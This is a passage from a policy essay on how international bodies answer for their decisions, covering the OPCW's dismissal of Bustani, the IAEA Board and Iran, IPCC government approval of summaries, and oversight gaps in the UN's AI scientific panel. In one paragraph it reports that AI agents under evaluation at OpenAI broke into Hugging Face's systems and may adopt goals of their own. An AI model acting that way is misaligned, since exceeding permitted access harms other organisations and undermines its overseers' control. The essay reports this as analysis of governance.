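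The judges found the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that heads of organizations have fixed terms partly to protect their independence, and would be open to political pressure if the states that appointed them could dismiss them at will. They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to defend themselves before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the accusations before the vote, but only to the governments that would vote on his dismissal.

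One can defend the members' decision. If governments cannot remove a bad head, perhaps nobody can. The tribunal's standard seems too narrow if members must keep for years someone who is incompetent but has done nothing gravely wrong. The OPCW had argued that an organization cannot work well once its members lose confidence in its head. *Casenote*, an article on the ruling, argues that judicial review of a chief officer's dismissal is contentious because the officer has a political role as well as an employment contract.

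The other reading is that a powerful state removed an inconvenient official. The United States lost in one organ, turned to another with an easier voting rule, and won without proving its charges to an independent body. The OPCW said it had renewed Bustani's appointment earlier because no other candidate was available. Bustani replied that it then found his successor in two months.

The second reading fits the procedure better, although Bustani may have managed the organization badly. The tribunal did not decide whether he had, because the lack of a fair process was enough to settle the case.

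The remedy gives powerful states little reason to behave differently. The United States got the new Director-General it wanted, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. The tribunal awarded him his lost salary through May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. The OPCW had to pay this from its budget, to which all its members contribute, including the seven that had voted to keep him.

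IAEA staff can use the same tribunal, so its judges would probably apply similar reasoning if the Board dismissed a Director General without a hearing. The founders of a new agency could avoid this problem by listing the grounds for removal, including serious incompetence, and giving the head a hearing before an independent panel. They could also require two-thirds of all members to vote for removal, so that abstentions would not make it easier to dismiss the head.

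### Iran's charge of political bias

Iran accuses both the Agency's staff and the Board of serving Western governments. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the Board before the September vote that the staff's reports were unprofessional and "politically influenced", and called the draft resolution an abuse of power. The United States had bombed Iranian facilities under the Agency's safeguards and was now sponsoring a resolution to punish Iran for keeping inspectors away from them. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that in November a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained that the Agency admitted the attacks had disrupted its work but would not identify them as the main cause.

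Najafi also argued that a finding of non-compliance requires credible and verifiable evidence, and that the Agency had never verified that Iran diverted nuclear material. But the Statute does not limit non-compliance to diversion, and the Board had acted on Iran's refusal to give access and information. The Statute also sets no standard of proof. This weakens Najafi's argument but supports his broader worry, because it leaves a majority of governments to decide what counts as enough evidence.

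He also argued that war had made inspections impossible. Under treaty law, states can sometimes suspend an obligation that events prevent them from performing, and the Agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons.

Grossi replied in a speech to the Security Council in October that giving access was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor reports in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The four Western governments added in November that Grossi had repeatedly said no technical obstacle remained and inspectors were ready to return. Iran nevertheless told the Agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

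Danger is a good reason to keep inspectors away from a site under attack, but a weaker excuse for not reporting what happened to the uranium, which Iran could do without letting anyone in. However, an honest report would reveal where the uranium is, and the IAEA shares its findings with a Board that includes the United States. Iran therefore has a security reason to stay silent even if it has no plan to build a weapon.

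In its resolution of June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board commends the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of the Agency and its head. This praise does not settle whether the staff are impartial, because the majority that Iran accuses of bias wrote it. A review by technical experts whom both sides accepted would be better evidence, but the experts would need access to the same confidential material.

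Grossi is also running for UN Secretary-General. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so his candidacy gives five governments leverage over him that the IAEA Statute does not provide. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reports that many see his program for UN reform as favorable to President Trump, and that analysts doubt China and Russia will support him. His candidacy does not prove that he tilted any report toward Washington, and the need to avoid a Chinese or Russian veto would give him reasons not to. A ban on seeking another international post while in office would remove this leverage.

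### States and people that votes leave out

After the September vote, Iran's mission complained that the Board had once again acted without consensus, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The rules do not require consensus, and a consensus rule would let any country with one ally on the Board escape a finding. Yet a country in the minority has few other ways to challenge the Board. The Statute sends unsettled disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but Iran could not sue the Agency there. The Board or the General Conference could ask the court for an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's authorization, but Iran would first need a majority in one of those two bodies.

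The voting rules do not require governments to abstain from decisions in which they have a direct stake, so the United States could vote on the consequences of its own air strikes. It can also expect to take part in the next such decision because its place among the designated members is secure, while most elected members will have left the Board within two years.

Individuals have no vote in the IAEA. The sanctions that followed the 2006 report harmed many Iranians who had no influence over the nuclear program, and their only representative in Vienna was the government whose conduct was in dispute. People living near a nuclear site also have a stake in how well inspectors do their job, but the Board normally meets in private, and outsiders often learn what is in its papers only when someone shows them to a journalist.

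A vote also cannot settle a question of fact. Twenty-three governments could decide that Iran had broken its obligations, but they still did not know where the uranium was, because there were no inspectors at the bombed sites.

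## How governments review the findings of the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists from many countries write its reports by assessing the published literature. Governments then go through the scientists' main conclusions line by line and must reach consensus on each one. Governments on the IAEA's Board, by contrast, decide what to do about an inspection report but do not edit it.

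### From outline to approved summary

Governments are involved from the start. Experts meet to draft an outline of a report. The Panel, which is made up of all member governments, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. The bureau of the responsible working group, a committee that governments elect, chooses authors from the nominees and may add others. The three working groups cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, which mainly means cutting emissions.

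Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second, normally for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every substantive comment. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the Panel has accepted the report.

The working group's co-chairs are also responsible for drafting a Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on it in writing and then meet the authors for about a week to approve it. The IPCC's procedures distinguish three kinds of endorsement.

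| Endorsement | How closely governments go through the text | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Line by line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Section by section | The longer text of the Synthesis Report, which draws the volumes together; overview chapters of methodology reports |
| Acceptance | No line-by-line discussion | The full reports of the working groups |

By accepting a report, governments declare that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced as a whole.

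At an approval meeting, the authors sit on a podium and answer objections from the floor. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when they cannot settle one there. If only a few delegations are unhappy, they join the authors in an informal huddle. If there are many, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If a few governments still object at the end, the meeting can keep the sentence and record their disagreement, but if many do, it usually deletes the sentence. Delegates seldom want the summary to name their country as a dissenter, though, and late at night cutting a sentence is quicker than isolating the government that objects to it.

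### Who decides what is accurate

The procedures make the lead authors responsible for the content of the chapters, subject to acceptance. The summary must be consistent with those chapters, and the meeting "should" consult the senior authors to ensure this. This wording gives the authors no explicit veto over the summary, but they have one in practice because, as De Pryck observes, the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. They can also resign. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report. After the authors threatened to leave, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed the next day.

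In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired the working group on impacts, compared the process to a pair of valves. Scientists can add findings to the summary or remove them, while governments can only remove them. Governments can therefore keep true findings out of the summary, but they cannot easily make the IPCC publish something false.

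Approval can also affect the chapters. After governments accept a report, the authors may make substantive changes to it only where needed for consistency with the summary, and they must list these changes in writing. A government that wanted to use this rule to alter a chapter would first have to persuade the same authors to accept its wording for the summary.

### The cuts in Berlin

In April 2014 delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the mitigation report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Robert Stavins, an economist who had jointly led the chapter on international cooperation, recounts in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that governments took up the summary's section on that subject at about ten on the last Friday night and would not discuss the draft in the full meeting. The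 co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to produce an acceptable text. The group deleted almost 75 percent of the draft, and the full meeting approved the rest at about three in the morning.

Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several, perhaps most, of the delegates in the contact group said they were negotiators in those talks. They had to approve an assessment of research on their own work, which Stavins called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Sometimes just one or two countries could get a sentence removed. Stavins did not blame any particular country, since nearly all the delegates behaved the same way.

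Delegates also removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by region or income. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, names Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. One deleted chart showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from Asia.

That July the journal *Science* published the chart, along with three articles by people who had worked on the report. David Victor and colleagues defended the country groupings. Victor doubted that scientists could have prevented the dispute by talking to diplomats sooner, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had given any sign of it. Navroz Dubash and colleagues wanted more early talks between scientists and diplomats. They argued that a summary is more influential than other technical reports because governments have to approve it, and that shielding the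 scientists from governments would reduce the IPCC's influence. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, and Jan Minx wrote that some governments had feared the groupings would put them at a disadvantage in the climate negotiations.

Edenhofer denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). In a letter to Stavins, IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), the three co-chairs pointed out that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the chapters and a longer technical summary were unaffected. The second point is a good one, which Stavins had also made. The first is weaker, because the authors agreed after midnight, when refusing would probably have left the summary with no section on international cooperation.

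Under the agreed standard, the summary must be consistent with the chapters. A government that strikes out a sentence because the chapters do not support it is holding the authors to account, in Grant and Keohane's sense. The procedure does not distinguish this from striking out an accurate sentence to protect a negotiating position, which is only a use of power over the authors.

### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

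The Berlin summary was unusual in how much text it lost relative to what it gained. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, published in 2007 and in 2013 and 2014. Every summary grew, by between 17 and 53 percent. The Berlin summary grew by 27 percent, although its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The process removed 33 words for every 100 it added to the Berlin summary, compared with 47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, whose negotiation was also tense, and between 7 and 17 for the other six.

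Politically sensitive passages usually got longer. Material on an apparent slowdown in warming grew from 54 to 128 words, and findings on global economic impacts from 113 to 259. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis for calculating how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit within a given temperature limit. *Changing climate change* describes how the IPCC authors had expected resistance and prepared their chapter for it. Governments reportedly approved the passage last, and it ended up almost twice as long as in the draft.

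Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the meeting, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigor and explanation. Changes during the meeting were more often about relevance to policy. An earlier study by Barkemeyer and colleagues found that approval often made summaries harder to read. Mach and colleagues left out references and the text in figures, and found that half of the summaries became easier to read on the same measure.

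This is good evidence that governments do not routinely remove much of the substance from the summaries, but weaker evidence that they do not weaken the findings, because a caveat adds words while weakening a claim. Field also co-wrote the study, and the summary that the team classified by hand came from the working group he had co-chaired. A delegate who wanted to weaken a finding would presumably ask for more "balance", and the team might well have recorded the change as adding balance.

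Another weakness is that approval sessions overrun, and not every government can take part until the end. During the approval of the most recent Synthesis Report, delegates worked for 72 hours straight. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* reports that the IPCC's chair admitted the Panel had "never finished an approval" on schedule, and that the mix of participants present did not meet its rules. A government that sent one person cannot work in shifts as a large delegation can.

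### The glacier error and the review of 2010

Neither the authors nor the member governments caught the IPCC's best-known mistake. A chapter of the 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but it stayed in. The claim was not in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments did not review it line by line.

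The error became a scandal soon after "Climategate", the 2009 controversy over climate scientists' private emails. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* attributes several changes in the IPCC's procedures to the two affairs. According to Hicks and Ward, the IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review how it worked, and the Council reported in August 2010.

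The Panel adopted many of the Council's recommendations in 2011. The Council had proposed an executive committee that would include some independent outsiders, but the Panel filled the committee it created with its own elected leaders. The Panel also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that requires authors, review editors, bureau members and technical staff to disclose interests that could bias their work. The policy does not cover government delegates, so it could not have prevented the conflict that Stavins described three years later.

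The new error protocol lets outsiders challenge a published report. Anyone can report an alleged mistake to the secretariat, which passes it to the current leaders of the working group concerned. They can dismiss the claim at that stage only if they all agree. If the chapter's authors then deny the error, the co-chairs appoint a small group to examine it. If that doesn't settle the matter, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who worked on neither the disputed report nor the current one. When everyone accepts that there is an error but disagrees about how to correct it, the IPCC can publish a "contested erratum" explaining the disagreement.

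The protocol covers only errors of fact that the authors could have avoided at the time, and excludes differences of opinion and later discoveries. It would have applied to the glacier date. Someone who thinks governments left an important finding out of a summary cannot use the protocol, because an omission is not an error of fact.

### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments can delay IPCC reports without changing their text, because they have to agree on when the reports will come out. Since 2024 they have failed at six in-person meetings in a row to set dates for the three main volumes of the seventh assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three finished in time for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a formal review of the world's progress on climate change that ends in late 2028. *IPCC breaks budget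 deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries resisting this. They say a slower schedule would allow more rigorous science, a lighter review load and wider participation.

At a session in Lima in October 2025, the IPCC proposed approving the volumes in May, June and July 2028. Antigua and Barbuda said that governments do not normally negotiate the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. A year later, in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed the choice to four options. The fastest would end in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*), so the two sides were about ten months apart.

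The case for going slower has some merit. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the volume on climate science would appear by then, although ministers could still use the other volumes at the closing summit if those came out in time. But Saudi Arabia and Russia are also large oil exporters, and they might prefer a stocktake without a new assessment of how to cut emissions.

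The dispute then spread to the budget. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) had described it in March as under significant pressure after the US withdrawal. Some countries rejected budget proposals they thought favored a particular timetable. A Chilean delegate explained in Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026) that without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. At an online session in early December 2026, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", and postponed the decision on the timetable again. More than 30 African countries had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to take part.

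According to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026), Skea said in April that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If that is right, the governments that wanted a later date have probably got one without persuading anybody, because a consensus rule favors those who gain from having no decision.

### Answering to governments and being believed

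Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific body loses credibility if governments are too involved in its work, but becomes irrelevant to policymakers if governments are not involved at all. The IPCC's supporters say that approval gives governments ownership of the findings, so they cannot dispute them later, but this is only partly true. After approving a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement. At the next UN climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

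Approval has more clearly helped people outside government. De Pryck notes that campaigners cite the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, and it presumably helps that the governments being sued approved them. Even Victor, who doubts that the IPCC can handle politically difficult topics, told Howard that an unqualified statement from it reflects tremendous consensus. Readers have good reason to believe the claims in an approved summary but can conclude very little from its omissions.

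An AI panel would face this problem as soon as it compared countries. If its scientists found that one country's models were much easier to misuse for building weapons than any other country's, the IPCC's rules would probably let that country keep the finding out of the summary, though not out of the underlying chapter. The UN AI Panel avoids this because no plenary of governments approves its reports, but that may make the reports easier to ignore. A compromise would be to let governments question the authors and attach signed objections to the summary, but not delete anything. A government that disliked a finding would then have to object openly and give its reasons.

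## Checks on the United Nations AI panel and dialogue

Governments cannot edit the UN AI Panel's reports, so it is less clear than at the IPCC who could correct the Panel's forty experts. A temporary advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the Panel and a global dialogue on AI policy in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). All 193 UN members then committed to creating both by adopting the Global Digital Compact in 2024, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. They settled the details by consensus in August 2025 in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

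The resolution confines both bodies to non-military AI. The Panel may only assess existing research, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments or companies what to do. A body with so little power needs fewer checks than an inspectorate would. But its reports may influence government decisions, and governments could give the Panel more to do when they review it in 2027.

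### What the resolution requires

| Matter | What resolution 79/325 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years in a personal capacity | Whether the Assembly can reject one name; who fills a vacancy |
| Balance | At most two members of the same nationality or affiliation; no UN employees | How many may come from one industry |
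| Conflicts of interest | Full disclosure at nomination and throughout the term | Who judges a conflict and what follows |
| Reporting | An annual report; exchanges with the Assembly up to twice a year | What happens if the answers are poor |
| Money | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that donors or the UN make public | Whether amounts and conditions must be public |
| Continuation | The Assembly may decide on it at the Compact's review | What happens if the Assembly decides nothing |

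The disclosure rule covers financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution does not name anyone to read the disclosures after appointment, decide whether an interest is serious, or tell a member to stay out of a discussion. The limit on affiliations counts each employer separately, so twenty AI companies with two employees each could in principle fill the whole Panel.

The Panel has no rules of procedure, and the resolution does not explain how it decides when members disagree. The resolution also has no clause on removing a member. If a member turned out to have hidden shares in an AI company, the Assembly could perhaps revoke the appointment, since the Assembly made it. But the member could reasonably ask, as José Bustani did, on what grounds and after what hearing, and would probably have no tribunal to go to, because Panel members are unpaid and do not work for the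 UN.

Outsiders have no formal way to complain. This already matters because the Panel has begun to assess particular companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the Panel's first thematic brief, which examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that basic cybersecurity had been lacking and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The resolution includes no procedure like the IPCC's error protocol that OpenAI could use if it thought the Panel had got a fact wrong. The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so errors are more likely in them.

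Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in negotiations over the Panel, attributes these gaps to a failure to agree. The developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write its rules and apply them to the colleagues who elected them, whereas governments set the rules for the IPCC.

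### How the forty got their seats

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, reviewed the candidates with UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. Hundreds of applicants presumably met these broad criteria, so the criteria cannot explain why Guterres picked these forty members.

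The Assembly appointed all forty members on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favor and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The US representative called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Inquirer, the United States also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about transparency has some merit, but the objection to ceding authority is hard to apply to the Panel because it has no authority over AI.

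Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. It said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a large state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list of forty members as a whole, Ukraine abstained on the entire list over its objection to one of them. No debate followed on whether the allegation was true or whether the bank role mattered.

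The Secretary-General therefore made the real choice, and the Assembly could in effect only veto the whole list, which hardly anyone wanted to do. The members serve until 11 February 2029, long after Guterres leaves office, so he will not be there to answer for the choice if it turns out badly.

### Writing the preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. It had four months to produce something for the first Global Dialogue in July. The United Kingdom had urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures.

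Bengio described part of the process to the Assembly on 19 June, in its first exchange with the co-chairs (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)). Members ranked and chose among seven working groups, and everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, at least one volunteer from each group joined a smaller team that made urgent editorial decisions at weekly meetings, which any member could attend. Most members had two or three meetings a week, which is a lot for unpaid work and must be easier for people whose employers give them the time.

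This openness lets the members check one another. But Bengio's briefing did not explain how they settled disagreements or what happened when a member had a stake in the subject. Ressa told the Assembly that when forty scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", so governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Nobody outside the Panel can verify this, because the report does not record who disagreed about what. Some members may have found even the agreed text too alarming. In September, a day after the brief on the OpenAI incident, several of them publicly warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). They included Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, who said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Readers cannot tell how many members agreed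 with Barral.

Governments could also ask questions at the June meeting. Each had three minutes, or five if it spoke for a group, before its microphone cut off. The European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given members' ties to technology companies and national research institutes. It also asked how the Panel kept its internal deliberations from members' employers. The co-chairs could answer later in writing. The Assembly can keep asking questions up to twice a year, but its only penalty for an evasive answer is to change or end the Panel's mandate.

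Questions can still influence what the Panel works on. The EU proposed nine topics for thematic briefs, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, asked how the Panel would help to narrow the gap in access to AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) describes the Panel's second brief, published in November, which advised countries that they could adapt open models or build narrower systems instead of relying on the most advanced ones. The Panel may have chosen this topic because it had listened to developing countries. The summit in Barbados, which opened the day after the brief was published, may also have influenced the choice.

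### The dispute over independence

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of either industry or governments. Dignum had served on the advisory body that first recommended the Panel, so the criticism did not come from people who wanted it to fail. Tucker and colleagues said explicitly that they had no evidence of capture.

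They made five demands, three of the Panel and two of the UN and its member states. The Panel should publish how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities and reaches conclusions. It should release meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its replies to expert feedback. It should also show disagreements openly and say how confident it is in each finding. The UN and its member states should provide for full declarations of Panel members' interests and of donors' amounts and conditions, a standing committee to judge conflicts, and rules on when members must step aside. They should also pool the Panel's funding, so that no single government pays for a particular output, and separate the scientists' work from the secretariat.

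The report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology sector. It gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind help. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public, which could reasonably include their size. The Panel needs more money. Bengio called the Madrid retreat vital and asked the Assembly to keep funding such meetings. Donors that pay for them could stop, which gives the four some leverage that the other 190 governments lack.

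Oweke counts four members, out of forty, whose main job is at a large US technology company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two, Barral and Microsoft research scientist Girmaw Abebe Tadesse. Four members cannot outvote the other thirty-six, but a few can hold out for softer wording when a text depends on consensus. If company employees were excluded, the Panel would lose some of the people who know most about advanced AI. Excluding them would also leave some industry influence in place, because industry funds so much academic research.

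Panel members can also have interests that are not commercial. Tucker and colleagues observed that the report gives most attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the Panel's most prominent members study. They did not doubt those members' integrity but wanted to know how the Panel had ranked its topics. The Hugging Face breach, a real incident involving a frontier company's agents, makes the emphasis look more reasonable, but it does not show how the Panel chose it. Tucker and colleagues also found it inconsistent that the report warns against safety assessments by developers while relying heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The Panel may have had little alternative, since companies often hold the best data on their models, but it could have said how it took the source into account.

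*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines Bengio's overlapping roles. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received a British government grant of up to £697,756 for AI safety research, and sat on the advisory board of the program that awarded the grant, although the board had no say in choosing recipients. Kahl presents this as a question for institutions, not an accusation, and cites the UN Panel as an example of good practice. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from certain matters.

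If so, the screening went further than the resolution required. But Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations in July, so outsiders could not tell who had agreed to recuse themselves from what. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's acknowledgment of conflicts does not establish that they affected any finding, and the brief that the Panel had published four days earlier was critical of OpenAI. Still, a public list of interests and recusals would have let readers judge for themselves before a newspaper raised the matter.

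The Panel's secretariat is a separate concern. Oweke says governments wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical help, and did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, and governments feared that one of them would use the Panel to promote itself. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, which was open to interpretation. The Office now coordinates the secretariat, under the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The United Nations says the secretariat also gives "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, but does not direct the scientific work. Even so, those who control drafting help and meeting budgets can influence the work of forty volunteers on a deadline.

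Of the five demands, the standing committee on conflicts would probably do the most good, because it would give members a specific body to answer to. National science academies could choose its members, which would meet the richer countries' objection to government influence. Publishing summaries of deliberations is more doubtful, since members might speak less freely about their own governments or employers. Releasing drafts, review comments and replies after a report is published, as the IPCC does, would let outsiders check the reasoning with less risk of inhibiting members. As of early December 2026, the Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy.

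### The Geneva Dialogue and the ITU's commission

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Stokel-Walker reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organizations. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs write the summary themselves, so governments cannot block it by withholding agreement. The first co-chairs, from Estonia and El Salvador, recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

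The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have more at stake. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Companies and civil society can attend the Dialogue, but the resolution describes these consultations as intergovernmental, so these groups may have less say than governments in the Dialogue's only negotiated result.

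Company executives also have access to the UN through the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, which was due to meet for the first time on 8 July, just after the Dialogue. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, according to Common Dreams. Stokel-Walker counts more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Amazon, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI.

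It is unclear to whom the commission answers. Resolution 79/325 did not create it, so the resolution's rules on disclosure, balance and appointment by the Assembly do not apply. The ITU convenes it, and presumably the ITU's member states could question the agency's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, about it, but she is also a member of the commission. An advisory group can do only limited harm, and the UN may benefit more from including companies than from excluding them. Oweke complained to Stokel-Walker that AI companies call for international action but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. However, the ITU also reviewed candidates for the Panel and helps to staff its secretariat, so the same agency supports an assessment of the AI industry and a commission on which the industry sits. Publishing the commission's terms of reference, its funding and its members'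 interests would make it easier to see whether one affects the other.

### The review in 2027

Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the Panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation expects that review in September 2027, during the Assembly's 82nd session. Paragraph 12 sets no end date, so neither body ends if governments fail to agree.

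The terms of all the Panel's members end on the same day in February 2029, and the resolution does not provide for extending them. Unless the Assembly appoints new members or renews the old ones, the Panel will still exist but have no members. A government could therefore end the Panel in effect, without winning a vote in 2027, by delaying the next appointments for long enough. The 2026 vote suggests that this would be difficult, since the United States forced a recorded vote but persuaded only Paraguay to join it.

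The Assembly will have little evidence to consider at the review. The Panel's first full annual report is due for the Dialogue in May, about four months before the review, so governments will judge the Panel on that report, the preliminary report and some briefs, without having seen whether its warnings prove accurate.

Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the review could give the Panel and the Dialogue "more teeth to start working on norms". The Assembly can act sooner, because any member can propose a resolution at any time. If governments want the Panel to help develop norms, they should first decide who judges its members' conflicts of interest and how to remove a member. They could not agree on procedures in 2025, when the Panel had no power, and agreement will be harder once its conclusions have more influence.

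## Multi-stakeholder boards and ICANN's Empowered Community

A few members of the UN AI Panel work for technology companies, but they sit as individuals and their employers did not appoint them. On a multi-stakeholder board, companies could hold seats or appoint people to them, alongside civil society, technical experts or users. This model is attractive for AI because companies have much of the expertise and governments do not represent everyone affected. But a board's founders first have to decide which groups count as stakeholders and how to divide the votes among them.

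### Two blocs at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a Swiss foundation that pays for health programs, divides its board's twenty voting members into two equal blocs. Under its bylaws (Global Fund 2022), the donor bloc has eight donors, one member from the private sector and one from a private foundation. The implementer bloc has seven developing countries, two nongovernmental organizations and one representative of people living with the diseases. The board tries to reach consensus first, but if it has to vote, a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each bloc.

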